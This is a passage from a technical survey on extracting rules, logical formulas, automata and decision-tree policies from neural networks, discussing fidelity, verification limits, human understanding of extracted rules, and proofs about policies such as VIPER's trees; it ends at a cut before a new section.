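The logic program replaces all the layers after the filters, which turns an existing network into a vertical design with the usual gap between pixels and concepts. The names can also mislead a reader. As Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a single unit can respond to several unrelated things, and its name may cover only one of them.

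Padalkar and colleagues compared NeSyFOLD with ERIC, an earlier system that extracts rules from filters with a method similar to a decision tree. In most cases, NeSyFOLD produced smaller rule sets with no loss of accuracy or fidelity. They also trained networks with Elite BackProp, a method that pushes the network to rely on a few strongly responding filters for each class. This made the rule sets significantly smaller without reducing accuracy or fidelity. The rules are shorter because the network relies on fewer filters, and this gain requires control over how the network is trained.

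### Networks that are formulas

Another approach is to train a network in such a way that its weights can be translated into logic without any approximation. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, does this with Łukasiewicz logic, the logic of degrees of truth that Logic Tensor Networks also use. The units work like KBANN's, but cut the total off at 0 and 1 instead of using the logistic function:

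output = min(1, max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

The reading is exact if every input lies between 0 and 1, every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and every bias has one of two values:

- The unit computes "and" if its bias is 1 minus the number of weights equal to 1.
- The unit computes "or" if its bias is the number of weights equal to −1.

In both cases, a weight of −1 means "not" and a weight of 0 means that the unit ignores the input. The braking rule "P and M and not F" has two weights of 1, so its bias is −1 and the unit computes P + M − F − 1. The output is 1 when there is a pedestrian, a moving car and no fence, and 0 for the other seven combinations.

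Some units with whole-number weights cannot be read as a single "and" or "or". A unit that computes A + B + C − 1 is active when at least two of its three yes-or-no inputs are true, like the M-of-N example, but "and" would need a bias of −2 and "or" a bias of 0. For such units, Leandro's method searches for the closest combination of simpler units and measures the remaining error. In these cases the resulting formula is a surrogate, like the other extracted rules.

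It is hard to make training end at whole numbers. Leandro compares three methods. One rounds the weights during training, and another adds a penalty that is zero only for weights of −1, 0 and 1. Both always reach whole-number weights, but the biases often don't fit. The third, an older optimisation method, only sometimes reaches whole-number weights. Leandro improved its chances by adding connections that skip a layer. A unit that merges such a connection with the layer's output has two weights of 1, so it computes "and" if its bias is −1 and "or" if its bias is 0. On heart-disease data, the added connections raised successful runs from none in ten to nine in ten.

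In tests on six small datasets, Leandro reports only one formula that needed no approximation. It came from MONK-3, an artificial benchmark about cartoon robots, and assigns a robot to the target class if it has neither a certain body shape nor a certain jacket colour. It classified 97.2% of the 432 test cases correctly. Leandro attributes the errors to noise in the data, but the benchmark's published definition suggests another cause. Robots with a green jacket and a sword also belong to the class, whatever their body shape. A formula that excludes octagonal bodies and blue jackets misses exactly 12 such robots, or 2.8% of the total. Extracting a formula without approximation therefore doesn't guarantee that the network has learned the whole rule.

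The networks can be read exactly, but so far they have also performed poorly on average. On the heart-disease data, the three training methods scored 57.0%, 60.7% and 60.0%, when always answering "healthy" would have scored 60.7%. Craven and Shavlik's ordinary C4.5 trees reached 71.0% on data from the same 303 patients. Leandro also presents a readable heart-disease formula with 85.0% accuracy, but this is hard to reconcile with the averages, because all ten runs of the method that produced it are listed as scoring 60.0%.

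### Evolving and compiling rule sets

Two other methods from 2026 only approximate the network and aim for very short rule sets. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) treats the network as a black box and evolves the rules. It starts with a population of 100 rule sets and scores each by how often its predictions match the network's. Over 200 generations, it recombines the best rule sets and randomly changes them, such as by moving a threshold or dropping a condition. It can also reward rule sets for having fewer conditions.

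They tested this on medical data about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes, using networks with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. When rule sets were judged only on how well they matched the network, they averaged between 39 and 197 conditions, depending on the dataset and how it was divided. When they were also judged on brevity, the averages fell to between 1.5 and 13.9. Accuracy on ordinary cases never fell by more than one percentage point, and it often rose.

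Kodavanti and colleagues evaluated the rule sets by accuracy and length, but fidelity can be partly inferred from their figures. In one breast-cancer test, the network classified every ordinary case correctly, so the rules' accuracy of 94.7% was also their fidelity. On unusual cases, with extreme values that the researchers had kept out of training, the network scored 75.9% and the rules 92.5%. Because the rules were so much more accurate, the two must have disagreed on at least 16.6% of those cases, which means that fidelity was at most 83.4% and the rules described the network poorly.

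The researchers also evolved rules without the original data, using random inputs within each feature's range. For heart disease, this lowered accuracy on ordinary cases by 3.7 to 6.5 percentage points. They suggest that the network behaves erratically on inputs unlike its training data, and that the rules also describe this behaviour. TREPAN's artificial patients could cause a similar problem, though TREPAN takes into account how common each value is when generating them.

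Gamal El-Din and colleagues built Bern2Edge to run classifiers on small, low-power chips. It first trains a compact student network to imitate the original. Each unit in the student transforms its input with an adjustable curve called a Bernstein polynomial. Bern2Edge uses the peaks, troughs and bends of each curve to divide the unit's range into intervals. It then combines intervals from the first layer into rules and keeps a small set that covers most of the training data. A small decision tree handles any input that no rule covers.

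On the telescope data, Bern2Edge needed 44 rules with an average of 1.9 conditions, while ECLAIRE needed 396 rules with an average of 3.8. Their accuracy was almost equal, at 84.4% and 84.6%. Bern2Edge's conditions are harder to read, because each requires a weighted sum of up to three features to lie between two limits. ECLAIRE's conditions compare one feature with one number, as in "length is above 40". Even if each feature is counted separately, Bern2Edge's rules contain about 250 terms, compared with about 1,500 for ECLAIRE. Bern2Edge's fidelity of 91.8% appears to be measured against the student, so it doesn't show how well the rules describe the original network.

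Short rules are also easier to verify formally. For 42.7% of the inputs that the rules had classified correctly, Gamal El-Din and colleagues could prove that adding noise of up to 5% of each feature's standard deviation would never change the rules' answer. For the student network, they could prove this for only 16.0%.

### The methods compared

The table lists the networks with available fidelity figures or other main results. Fidelity is measured on test examples unless otherwise noted.

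| Method | Access needed | Output | Largest network in these tests | Reported fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | Answers only | Tree with m-of-n tests | 1 hidden layer, up to 40 units | 85.7–95.9% |
| NeuroRule | Answers only | If–then rules | 2 hidden layers, 48 units | 94.7% in one test, calculated from accuracy |
| M-of-N | Weights and training data | Named m-of-n rules | Network built from 21 rules | 93% and 99%, on training examples |
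| DeepRED | Activity of every layer | If–then rules | 3 hidden layers, 112 units | 89.3% |
| ECLAIRE | Activity of every layer | If–then rules | 3 hidden layers, 112 units | 89.4% |
| NeSyFOLD | Activity of the last filters | Logic program with named filters | Deep image classifiers | Mostly no lower than ERIC's |
| Łukasiewicz networks | Weights, after special training | Logical formula | Small networks, up to 111 inputs | Exact if every unit meets the conditions |
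| Bern2Edge | Weights of a specially trained student | Rules about weighted sums | 2 hidden layers, 96 units | 91.8–94.6%, apparently to the student |

The percentages can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different tasks, except for those of DeepRED and ECLAIRE, which were tested on the same data. The networks are also very small by current standards. The largest network in the table that the rules describe completely, from input to output, has 112 hidden units. NeSyFOLD handles much larger networks, but it leaves most of the network unchanged and writes rules only for the last part.

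## Limits on extracted rules: fidelity, size and human understanding

Most of the rule sets in the previous section matched their networks on 86% to 99% of cases. This agreement does not establish how accurate the rules are, how they behave on untested cases, or whether a person can follow them.

### What a fidelity figure implies

Suppose a network sorts loan applications into "approve" and "refuse" and is right 90% of the time. Rules extracted from it have a fidelity of 95%, so the two disagree on 5% of applications. With only two possible answers, one of them must be right in each disagreement. If it is always the network, the rules are 85% accurate. If it is always the rules, they are 95% accurate. For any two-class task,

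accuracy of network − (1 − fidelity) ≤ accuracy of rules ≤ accuracy of network + (1 − fidelity)

The 5% of cases where the rules and the network disagree can include many of the network's mistakes, as happened with TREPAN's tree for promoters. If the network were 95% accurate, rules with 95% fidelity could be right every time and reproduce none of its mistakes. A developer looking for mistakes should therefore measure fidelity separately on the cases the network gets wrong.

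Rare outcomes cause a similar problem. If a fraud detector flags 1% of payments, the rule "never flag" has a fidelity of 99%, although it doesn't explain how the detector recognises fraud. Measuring fidelity separately for flagged and unflagged payments exposes the problem, because the rule scores 100% on the unflagged payments and 0% on the flagged ones. Stan and colleagues recommend separate checks like these because a single explicit model of a whole network tends to lose detail about small groups.

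Fidelity also measures only whether the extracted rules give the same answers as the network, not whether they do so for the same reasons. In the X-ray study, three trees that relied on different image filters imitated the network almost equally well. The reasons can matter legally, for example when a bank forbids its lending model to use postcodes. Stan and colleagues point out that a model can reconstruct much of the same information from property values and the types of local business. An extracted rule set without postcodes is therefore weak evidence that the model's decisions do not depend on where people live.

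### What random tests can establish

Suppose a developer tries 3,000 new cases, drawn at random, and finds no disagreement between rules and network. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^3000

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, if n tests show no disagreement, the limit is 3/n. Even a perfect match on the 303 heart patients in TREPAN's tests would have left a disagreement rate of up to about 1% possible. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million tests without a disagreement.

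A system that departs from its extracted rules in only 0.1% of cases would still do so 1,000 times a day if it handled a million payments a day.

The limit applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. A kind of case that makes up one in 10,000 inputs has a 74% chance of being absent from 3,000 tests, and it may become common once the system is in use. An attacker also doesn't choose inputs at random. For example, a fraudster who knows the published rules can look for payments that the rules would flag but the network lets through. To handle gradual changes in the data, Stan and colleagues suggest extracting the rules again on a schedule and raising an alarm when fidelity falls.

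### Describing the network or describing the world

When extracted rules disagree with the network, the rules are not necessarily at fault. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that researchers were pursuing two goals under one name. Some use a network to find accurate, readable rules that describe the world, and the rules then replace the network. Zhou calls this rule extraction *using* neural networks. Others want to describe the network itself, which Zhou calls rule extraction *for* neural networks.

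Fidelity and accuracy conflict wherever the network is wrong. If the network refuses a loan that it should have approved, copying the refusal in the rules raises their fidelity and lowers their accuracy, while correcting it does the opposite. Rules with perfect fidelity have the same accuracy as the network, so rules that are more accurate than the network must have imperfect fidelity. An extraction method that Zhou and two colleagues published in 2003 had this conflict in practice. One setting gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and another gave moderate fidelity and high accuracy.

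Zhou proposes dropping one of the four usual criteria for judging extracted rules, depending on the goal. Researchers who want to replace the network should ignore fidelity, and those who want to understand it should ignore accuracy. Both should still consider consistency and comprehensibility.

In one result from the previous section, the rules that Kodavanti and colleagues evolved were much more accurate than the network itself on unusual breast-cancer cases. This helps a clinic that plans to use the rules, but it also makes them a poor guide for a clinic that keeps the network and wants to know how it will behave.

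Zhou considers replacing the network the main goal and understanding it a secondary one. An auditor would probably put understanding first, since the deployed network makes the decisions. If fidelity doesn't matter, using a network is worthwhile only if it leads to better rules than a program could learn from the data alone. It did for heart disease, where TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the trees that C4.5 learned from the data.

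### Exact conversions that nobody can read

Perfect fidelity is possible for a large class of networks. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is either on or off. While the same units stay on, the whole network computes a single weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.

A network might have one input, x, and two units that compute max(0, x − 1) and max(0, x − 3). Its output is the first value minus the second.

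| Input | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is at most 1 | off | off | 0 |
| x is above 1 and at most 3 | on | off | x − 1 |
| x is above 3 | on | on | 2 |

A tree that first tests whether x is above 1, and then whether it is above 3, reproduces this network exactly. The same method works for any feedforward network of ReLU units. The tree tests each unit in turn, starting from the first layer, and has a formula at the end of each branch.

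The number of branches is a problem because n units can produce up to 2ⁿ patterns. Thirty units allow up to 1,073,741,824. The largest network that the previous section's rules described completely had 112 units, which allow up to about 5 × 10³³ patterns.

Many of these patterns may never occur. In the example, the second unit can't be on while the first is off, which leaves three of the four patterns. The number of inputs also limits how many patterns can occur. A single layer of 30 units with two inputs has at most 466 patterns. With ten inputs the limit is about 53 million, and with 30 it reaches the full billion.

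Following one case through the tree takes only 30 tests, so an exact account of a single decision is much shorter than an account of the whole network. But each test compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, and none of the sums corresponds to a named concept. A list of 30 such sums would hardly explain a decision to a loan applicant.

The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. A single m-of-n condition can replace hundreds of if–then rules, but it cannot do the same for parity, the odd-or-even task from the previous section. With 20 bits, if–then rules need a separate line for each of the 524,288 combinations that contain an odd number of 1s. A program that counts the 1s and checks whether the total is odd is only a few lines long.

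### How hard it is to find and check rules

Even when a short description exists, finding it may take a long time. According to Zhou, Golea showed in 1996 that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases. Golea found the same for learning rules directly from data, so skipping the network does not avoid the problem in general. No known method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. These results concern the worst case, so extracting rules from a particular network may still be easy.

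Checking an extracted rule is hard too. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studies rules that link a condition on the input to a condition on the output, such as "if income is above 50,000, the score is above 0.7". The rule has to hold for every possible input, so a sample of cases can't confirm it. For feedforward ReLU networks that have rational weights and compute without rounding, checking is co-NP-complete. This means that a false rule always has a counterexample that a computer can verify quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to confirm every true rule.

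The on-off patterns help explain the difference between refuting a rule and confirming it. To refute a rule, it is enough to state which units are on and which parts of the conditions hold. This leaves a set of linear inequalities, and a computer can quickly check whether any input satisfies them. Confirming a rule may require the computer to check every pattern and find no such input.

Wurm proved that a general shortcut would also solve the famous logic problem of deciding whether any assignment of "true" and "false" satisfies a given formula. The proof turns each formula into a network whose output reaches 1 only if such an assignment exists. The rule "the output is always below 1" is then true exactly when the formula has no solution.

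Simpler rules don't help in the worst case. The same result holds for thresholds on single inputs, weighted sums, m-of-n conditions and statements such as "a higher income never lowers the score". It also holds for networks of on-off units whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1.

A further theorem shows that if a ReLU network's numerical output varies at all, no finite set of rules about thresholds, weighted sums or m-of-n conditions can determine it completely. For example, "if income is between 20,000 and 30,000, the score is between 0.4 and 0.5" doesn't determine where in that band the score falls. More rules make the bands narrower, but no finite number reduces every band to a single value. The theorem covers rules that state their conditions on input and output separately. It doesn't apply to the exact trees above, because their branches end in formulas that contain the inputs. It also matters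 less for classifiers, since rules can determine a class without determining the exact underlying score.

Some rules are nevertheless easy to prove. Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but Thrun had built a kind of verification into extraction in 1995. Thrun's method, validity interval analysis, passes ranges of values through a network instead of single cases. For example, the braking unit from the first section brakes when 1.7·P + 2.4·M − 3.1·F exceeds 3.2. If there is a fence, F is 1, and the sum can't exceed 1.0 for any values of P and M between 0 and 1. "Never brake when there is a fence" therefore holds for every input. In networks with several layers, the ranges can become wider than the values the units take, so the method may fail to prove a true rule.

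### What people can do with rules

The number of rules and conditions is easy to count, but it is only a proxy for how hard the rules are to understand. Calegari, Ciatto and Omicini (2020), in *On the integration of symbolic and sub-symbolic techniques for XAI*, define interpretability as the mental effort people need to understand how an algorithm works or why it gives its results. Measuring that effort requires experiments with people.

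In 2011, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues published a study in which students answered questions using binary trees, if–then rules, rules based on weighted sums, or decision tables, which are grids that list combinations of conditions with their outcomes. The students were fastest, most accurate and most confident with the tables, and preferred them. Larger versions generally led to slower and less accurate answers. The advantage of tables may not last as models grow, because a full table for ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 entries.

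A classification tree's total size may matter less than the part of it a reader has to use. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) analysed 69 people's answers to 98 questions about such trees. The most important factor was how deep into the tree a person had to go to answer. By that measure, a big tree can be easy to use for one loan application even if it is very hard to grasp as a whole.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied what makes rule sets difficult for people. The rules described the food and medicine of fictional aliens, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out the system's answer, check a suggested answer, or decide whether a change to the input would make a suggested answer right or wrong. Newly defined concepts affected performance more than conditions that appeared in several rules. This suggests that shortening a rule set by naming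 a repeated combination of conditions, a common technique, doesn't necessarily make it easier.

Stan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Confalonieri and colleagues, who found that extracted explanations can become easier to understand if they use familiar terms from an ontology, a structured vocabulary of the field.

All these tasks test whether people can follow a model, but people who supervise one also have to notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 participants, across a series of experiments, to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, which were the same in both cases. Those who saw a short formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but seeing the formula made people worse at spotting and correcting the model's large mistakes.

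Stan and colleagues mention two likely causes, information overload and anchoring, which is the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. They also cite a review by Kliegr and colleagues of twenty cognitive biases that can distort how people read rules. The apartment models were weighted sums, so the result may not fully apply to extracted rules. It does show that predicting a model's output and catching its errors are separate skills.

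### How the field tests its own explanations

Experiments like these are unusual in research on symbolic explanations. The review by Stan and colleagues, which covers 273 papers from January 2017 to June 2025, calls human-subject studies "scarce" but gives no count. It also finds that researchers evaluate their methods in very different ways, which makes the results hard to compare.

The review finds that for tabular data, pruned rule lists and compact trees often combine high fidelity with a manageable length. For images, it finds that the rules tend to become unreadably long or to cover only a small part of what the network does.

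The lack of human studies weakens the review's claim that people readily understand rules, logic and concepts, which comes first in its list of benefits. The review also cautions that symbolic form alone doesn't make something understandable, and that a tree with ten levels might overwhelm a layperson. The experiments above support this caution better than they support the claim.

Stan and colleagues' selection of papers may exaggerate the scarcity. They searched highly ranked journals and conferences in artificial intelligence and related areas, but none of the conferences on their list is devoted to human–computer interaction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, presented their experiments at CHI, the largest conference in that field. However, Stan and colleagues report that removing the filter on journals and conferences did not change their qualitative conclusions.

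For high-stakes uses, they recommend user studies or tests designed around auditors' work. The apartment experiments suggest that such tests should include cases where the model is badly wrong. A test that only measured how well people predict the model's answers would have made the visible formula look like a clear improvement.

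## Extracting automata and control policies, and verifying them

The classifiers in the last two sections give one answer for each input. Other networks read a sequence symbol by symbol, or choose one action after another, so each step affects what comes next. Researchers usually describe networks that read sequences as automata, and networks that choose actions as decision trees or short programs. Software can prove facts about these descriptions much more easily than about the networks, but the proofs do not automatically apply to the networks.

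### Learning an automaton from a network

A recurrent neural network updates its state vector, a list of numbers, after each symbol it reads. A classifier then uses the final vector to accept or reject the sequence. A finite automaton also accepts or rejects sequences, using a fixed number of states and a table of transitions between them.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) obtains an automaton from a network with L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* needs a "teacher" that answers two kinds of query. A *membership query* asks whether the teacher accepts a given string. An *equivalence query* proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

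Weiss and colleagues use the network as the teacher for L*. Suppose the network has learned to accept strings of 0s and 1s that never contain two 1s in a row. L* begins with the empty string, 0 and 1. The network accepts all three, so L* proposes an automaton with a single state that accepts everything. The network rejects 11, so that string is a counterexample. L* then records whether the network accepts each string and whether it still accepts the string with a 1 added to the end.

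| String | Accepted? | Accepted with a 1 added? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | yes | A |
| 0 | yes | yes | A |
| 1 | yes | no | B |
| 10 | yes | yes | A |
| 11 | no | no | C |
| 110 | no | no | C |
| 111 | no | no | C |

Strings with the same pair of answers share a state. The new automaton starts in A, where a 0 changes nothing and a 1 leads to B. From B, a 0 leads back to A and a 1 leads to C, which it never leaves. The automaton accepts a string if it finishes in A or B, so it accepts exactly the strings with no two 1s in a row, which is the correct rule.

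### Searching for a disagreement

Membership queries only require running the network. Equivalence queries are harder, because there are infinitely many strings to compare. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by building a second, rougher automaton. They divide the possible state vectors into regions, treat each region as a state, and follow both automata in parallel.

Suppose the network's state is a single number: about 0.1 for strings in A, 0.5 for strings in B and 0.9 for strings in C. At first, all numbers belong to one region, so the empty string and the string 1 share a region, although L* puts them in different states. To find out which automaton is wrong, the method adds a 1 to both strings and runs the network on them. The network accepts 1 and rejects 11, so the empty string and 1 do belong in different states, and the method splits the region at, say, 0.3. A similar conflict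 between 1 and 11 leads to a second split at 0.7. The two automata now agree, and the extraction ends. If the network's answers had matched the rougher automaton instead, L* would have received a counterexample and revised its proposal.

Every counterexample is genuine, because the method checks it on the network, but a confirmation is less reliable. The rougher automaton follows only one example from each region, so it could miss a network's state drifting gradually from 0.1 to 0.4 over fifty repetitions of "10". *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), which gives a computer-checked proof of L*, makes the same distinction. It requires the teacher to return only genuine counterexamples, which a network used in this way does. It treats the claim that the teacher confirms only correct automata as an additional assumption, which such a network does not satisfy.

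*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a simpler method, which merges strings that give a recurrent network the same state vector. If the vectors are exactly equal, the same later symbols will produce the same vectors after either string, because the next vector depends only on the current one and the next symbol. The resulting automaton is therefore exact, provided that the network has only finitely many state vectors.

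### Faults behind perfect test scores

Weiss and colleagues first tested their method on seven standard small languages and recovered the correct automaton for each in under two seconds. They then trained networks on 54 randomly generated automata. In 36 cases, the extracted automaton matched the training language exactly.

The method also found errors that testing had missed. One network had learned to recognise simple e-mail addresses and scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Yet it also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an "@". The method found each of these counterexamples in less than four seconds, while random sampling found no new ones in 400 seconds.

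L* did not extract a usable description of this network. After about three minutes, it proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned.

Another network had learned to check whether brackets balance, and it classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. No finite automaton can do this for unlimited nesting, since it would need a new state for each level. L* produced a series of automata, each of which handled one more level than the last. The search also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

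### Automata from transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use attention to compare all the symbols with one another instead of carrying a state vector from one symbol to the next. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, therefore trained a recurrent network to imitate a transformer and applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to the recurrent network. For the 11 languages that the transformer had learned, the extracted automata agreed with the transformer on 95% to 100% of strings.

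Zhang and colleagues also extracted automata with about 30 states for languages that need only a few, and took this as a sign that the transformer had memorised sequences. One of these languages, the binary numbers divisible by three, needs only three states. But the automaton extracted for it matched the transformer on only 69% of strings, and the recurrent imitation matched the transformer on 65%, so the automaton's size is weak evidence about the transformer.

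Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, left out the imitation step and used the transformer's activations just before its output layer as the state. They trained one-layer transformers on seven small languages and, for each language, recovered the intended automaton in at least two of three runs.

One of their results shows that a confirmation can be misleading. For parity, the odd-or-even task described earlier, two of the three runs returned the correct automaton, but the transformers were right only 46% of the time near the end of 100-symbol strings. The search had covered only short strings, and the automaton described the transformers' behaviour on those.

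Adriaensen and Maene also trained transformers only on strings that belong to the language. The extracted automata showed that these transformers often failed to learn a dead end like state C above. A common scoring method would have missed this failure because it ignores everything after the first symbol that the transformer marks as invalid.

A state machine can also seem to fit a network that has learned nothing. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, generated sequences from a random process with four hidden states, trained small transformers on them, and grouped the transformers' activations into four clusters. When the symbols clearly revealed the hidden states, the transitions between clusters resembled those of the true process, with an error of 0.114, but the error for an untrained transformer was only slightly higher, at 0.120. When the symbols were less informative,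 training clearly reduced the error (0.221 against 0.271). When they were barely informative, the trained transformer did no better than random labels.

In theory, an automaton can also need to be far larger than the transformer it describes. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with N can count up to 2^(2^N). An automaton needs a separate state for each step of that count, or about 18 billion billion states for N = 6. Checking whether two transformers accept the same strings can take memory that grows exponentially with their size. These are worst cases, and a transformer trained on an ordinary task may have a much shorter description.

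### VIPER: a tree that imitates an agent

A *policy* determines which action an agent takes in each situation. In reinforcement learning, a network learns a policy by trying actions and receiving rewards. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which turns such a network into a decision tree.

The obvious approach is to record the network's games and fit a tree to them. But a good player rarely gets into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get out of it. After its first mistake, the tree faces situations unlike any in its training data. VIPER avoids this with a method from an earlier algorithm called DAgger:

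1. It runs the network and records each situation along with the network's action.
2. It fits a tree to a weighted sample of these examples.
3. It runs the tree and records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches.
4. It adds these examples to the collection and repeats steps 2 and 3, then keeps the best tree.

The weighting in step 2 is VIPER's own addition. The weight of a situation s is

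weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum taken over all actions a

V(s) is the total future reward if the network stays in control, and Q(s, a) is the total if the agent first takes action a and the network then takes over. Suppose a pedestrian is close ahead of a car. Braking is worth 100 and driving on is worth −900, so the weight is 1,000. On an empty road, driving on is worth 100 and braking 98, so the weight is 2. VIPER samples the first situation 500 times as often as the second.

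A policy's fidelity to the expert's can be a poor guide to its performance. Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task in which one policy differs from the expert's at a single step and earns no reward, while another differs at almost every step and earns nearly the maximum.

### What the solver proved

The table shows the main results. "Nodes" counts both the tests in a tree and its final decisions.

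| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward | Nodes | Property proved for the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 | Small changes to five chosen situations do not alter its action |
| Toy Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 | It never loses, after a repair |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 200 | 200 | 3 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 | None |

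The rewards for both versions of Pong and for cart-pole are the highest possible. Weighting made the trees much smaller. Without it, a perfect tree for Atari Pong needed 7,967 nodes. The trees may still be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER does not achieve the best balance between size and performance.

In toy Pong, a paddle has to stop a bouncing ball from reaching the floor. The tree never loses if a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. Bastani and colleagues wrote the ball's motion and the tree's decisions as linear formulas, then used the Z3 solver to search for an exception.

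Z3 found an exception in which the paddle could swing back and forth and miss the ball if the ball started near the edge of the screen. The tree had scored perfectly in 50 test games despite this fault. The researchers fixed it in two ways, by adding a test at the top of the tree or by lengthening the paddle slightly. After either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that no exceptions remained.

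These proofs also depend on a model of the world. The toy Pong proof assumes that the ball has a minimum vertical speed, and the cart-pole proof replaces the true physics with a linear approximation. For Atari Pong, the researchers had no model of the game's motion, so they could not prove that the tree wins. The tree receives positions and speeds instead of pixels, so the proof does not cover errors in extracting those values from the screen.

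Checking the tree took under three seconds for each of the five situations in Atari Pong. Reluplex, a tool that checks networks directly, took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of them on a comparable network, and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

### Policies as programs

A tree that software can verify may still be too large for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER for this. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) addresses the problem by converting networks into trees and then pruning them.

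Other researchers write policies as short programs. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents programs that choose how to order jobs. One sample rule gives priority to the job with the most work remaining if a weighted sum of five features is above zero. The sum rises with the number of operations available and falls when their durations vary widely. Unlike a neural policy, the rule lets a user see both effects from the signs of the weights. The paper bases its case for readability on such examples and leaves tests with people to future work.

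In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 policies to imitate expert networks and compared policy types on the same tasks. The types were ordinary trees, trees that test weighted sums, linear formulas and small neural networks. To compare the best policies fairly, they rewrote each as a plain Python program without loops or hidden operations.

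One of their programs controls a car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. It computes three scores from the car's position x and velocity v, and takes the action with the highest:

- push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

Near the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5, a car moving right at 0.02 gets scores of −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the program pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the program pushes left. The program builds momentum by pushing in the direction the car is already moving. All the arithmetic is visible, but a reader has to try some values to notice the strategy.

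No type of policy was best on every task. Small neural networks gave the best balance of reward and simplicity in a moon-landing task, and trees gave the best balance in Pong. In the Atari game Seaquest, where each situation is described by 180 numbers, none of the simplified policies reached the target score. Kohler and colleagues used two proxies for simplicity, a program's size and the time it took to choose an action. The two can give different results, because a large tree can still choose quickly by following only one branch for each decision.

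### When a proof about the tree covers the network

The toy Pong proof shows that the repaired tree never loses, but it doesn't cover the network that the tree imitates. Bastani and colleagues note that the original network didn't have the fault Z3 found in the tree, but that they couldn't tell whether it had others. Although the tree and the network had both scored perfectly, they behaved differently in a situation where the difference decided the game.

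A proof about a tree applies to a deployed system only if the tree itself controls the system or someone has proved a limit on how far the network can depart from the tree. Suppose a tree always stops a car at least 2 metres from a pedestrian, and the network's stopping distance is never more than 0.5 metres longer than the tree's. The network then always stops the car at least 1.5 metres away. The limit has to hold in every relevant situation, not just on average. Finding it requires analysing the network, which is the difficult task that extraction was supposed to avoid.

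Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose a way to obtain such a limit for a one-layer transformer. They approximate the transformer with a weighted automaton, which has a number on each transition, and bound the error for every string up to a chosen length. The method needs a table with a row and a column for each of those strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2.5 billion strings of up to two tokens, so the table would have about 6 × 10^18 entries. They have not yet applied the method to a real transformer.

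A proof's value therefore depends on how engineers use the extracted policy. If the tree *replaces* the network, the proof applies directly, and it no longer matters how closely the two agree. However, the tree may perform worse than the network, as it did by about 4% for the half-cheetah. For a game like Seaquest, there may be no adequate tree to deploy.

A verified tree can also serve as a fallback for the network, with a monitor that hands control to the tree when the network is about to do something unsafe. *Intersymbolic AI* (Platzer, 2024) describes several systems that combine learned controllers with theorem proving, some of which use a related monitoring technique called ModelPlex. The handover has to happen while the tree can still recover. In toy Pong, the proof covers balls that start in the upper half of the screen, so the monitor would have to switch before the ball leaves that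 half. If it switched only when the ball was just above the floor and the paddle was on the other side, the tree would lose too.

If the tree only explains the network, a proof about the tree guarantees nothing about the system in use. A fault found in the tree is still useful, because engineers can test whether the network shares it. Weiss and colleagues tested every counterexample on the network, so the faulty e-mail addresses are known to be the network's errors. In toy Pong, the same check showed that the missed ball was the tree's error, so there was no reason to repair the network.

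## Recovering formulas and programs from a network's internals

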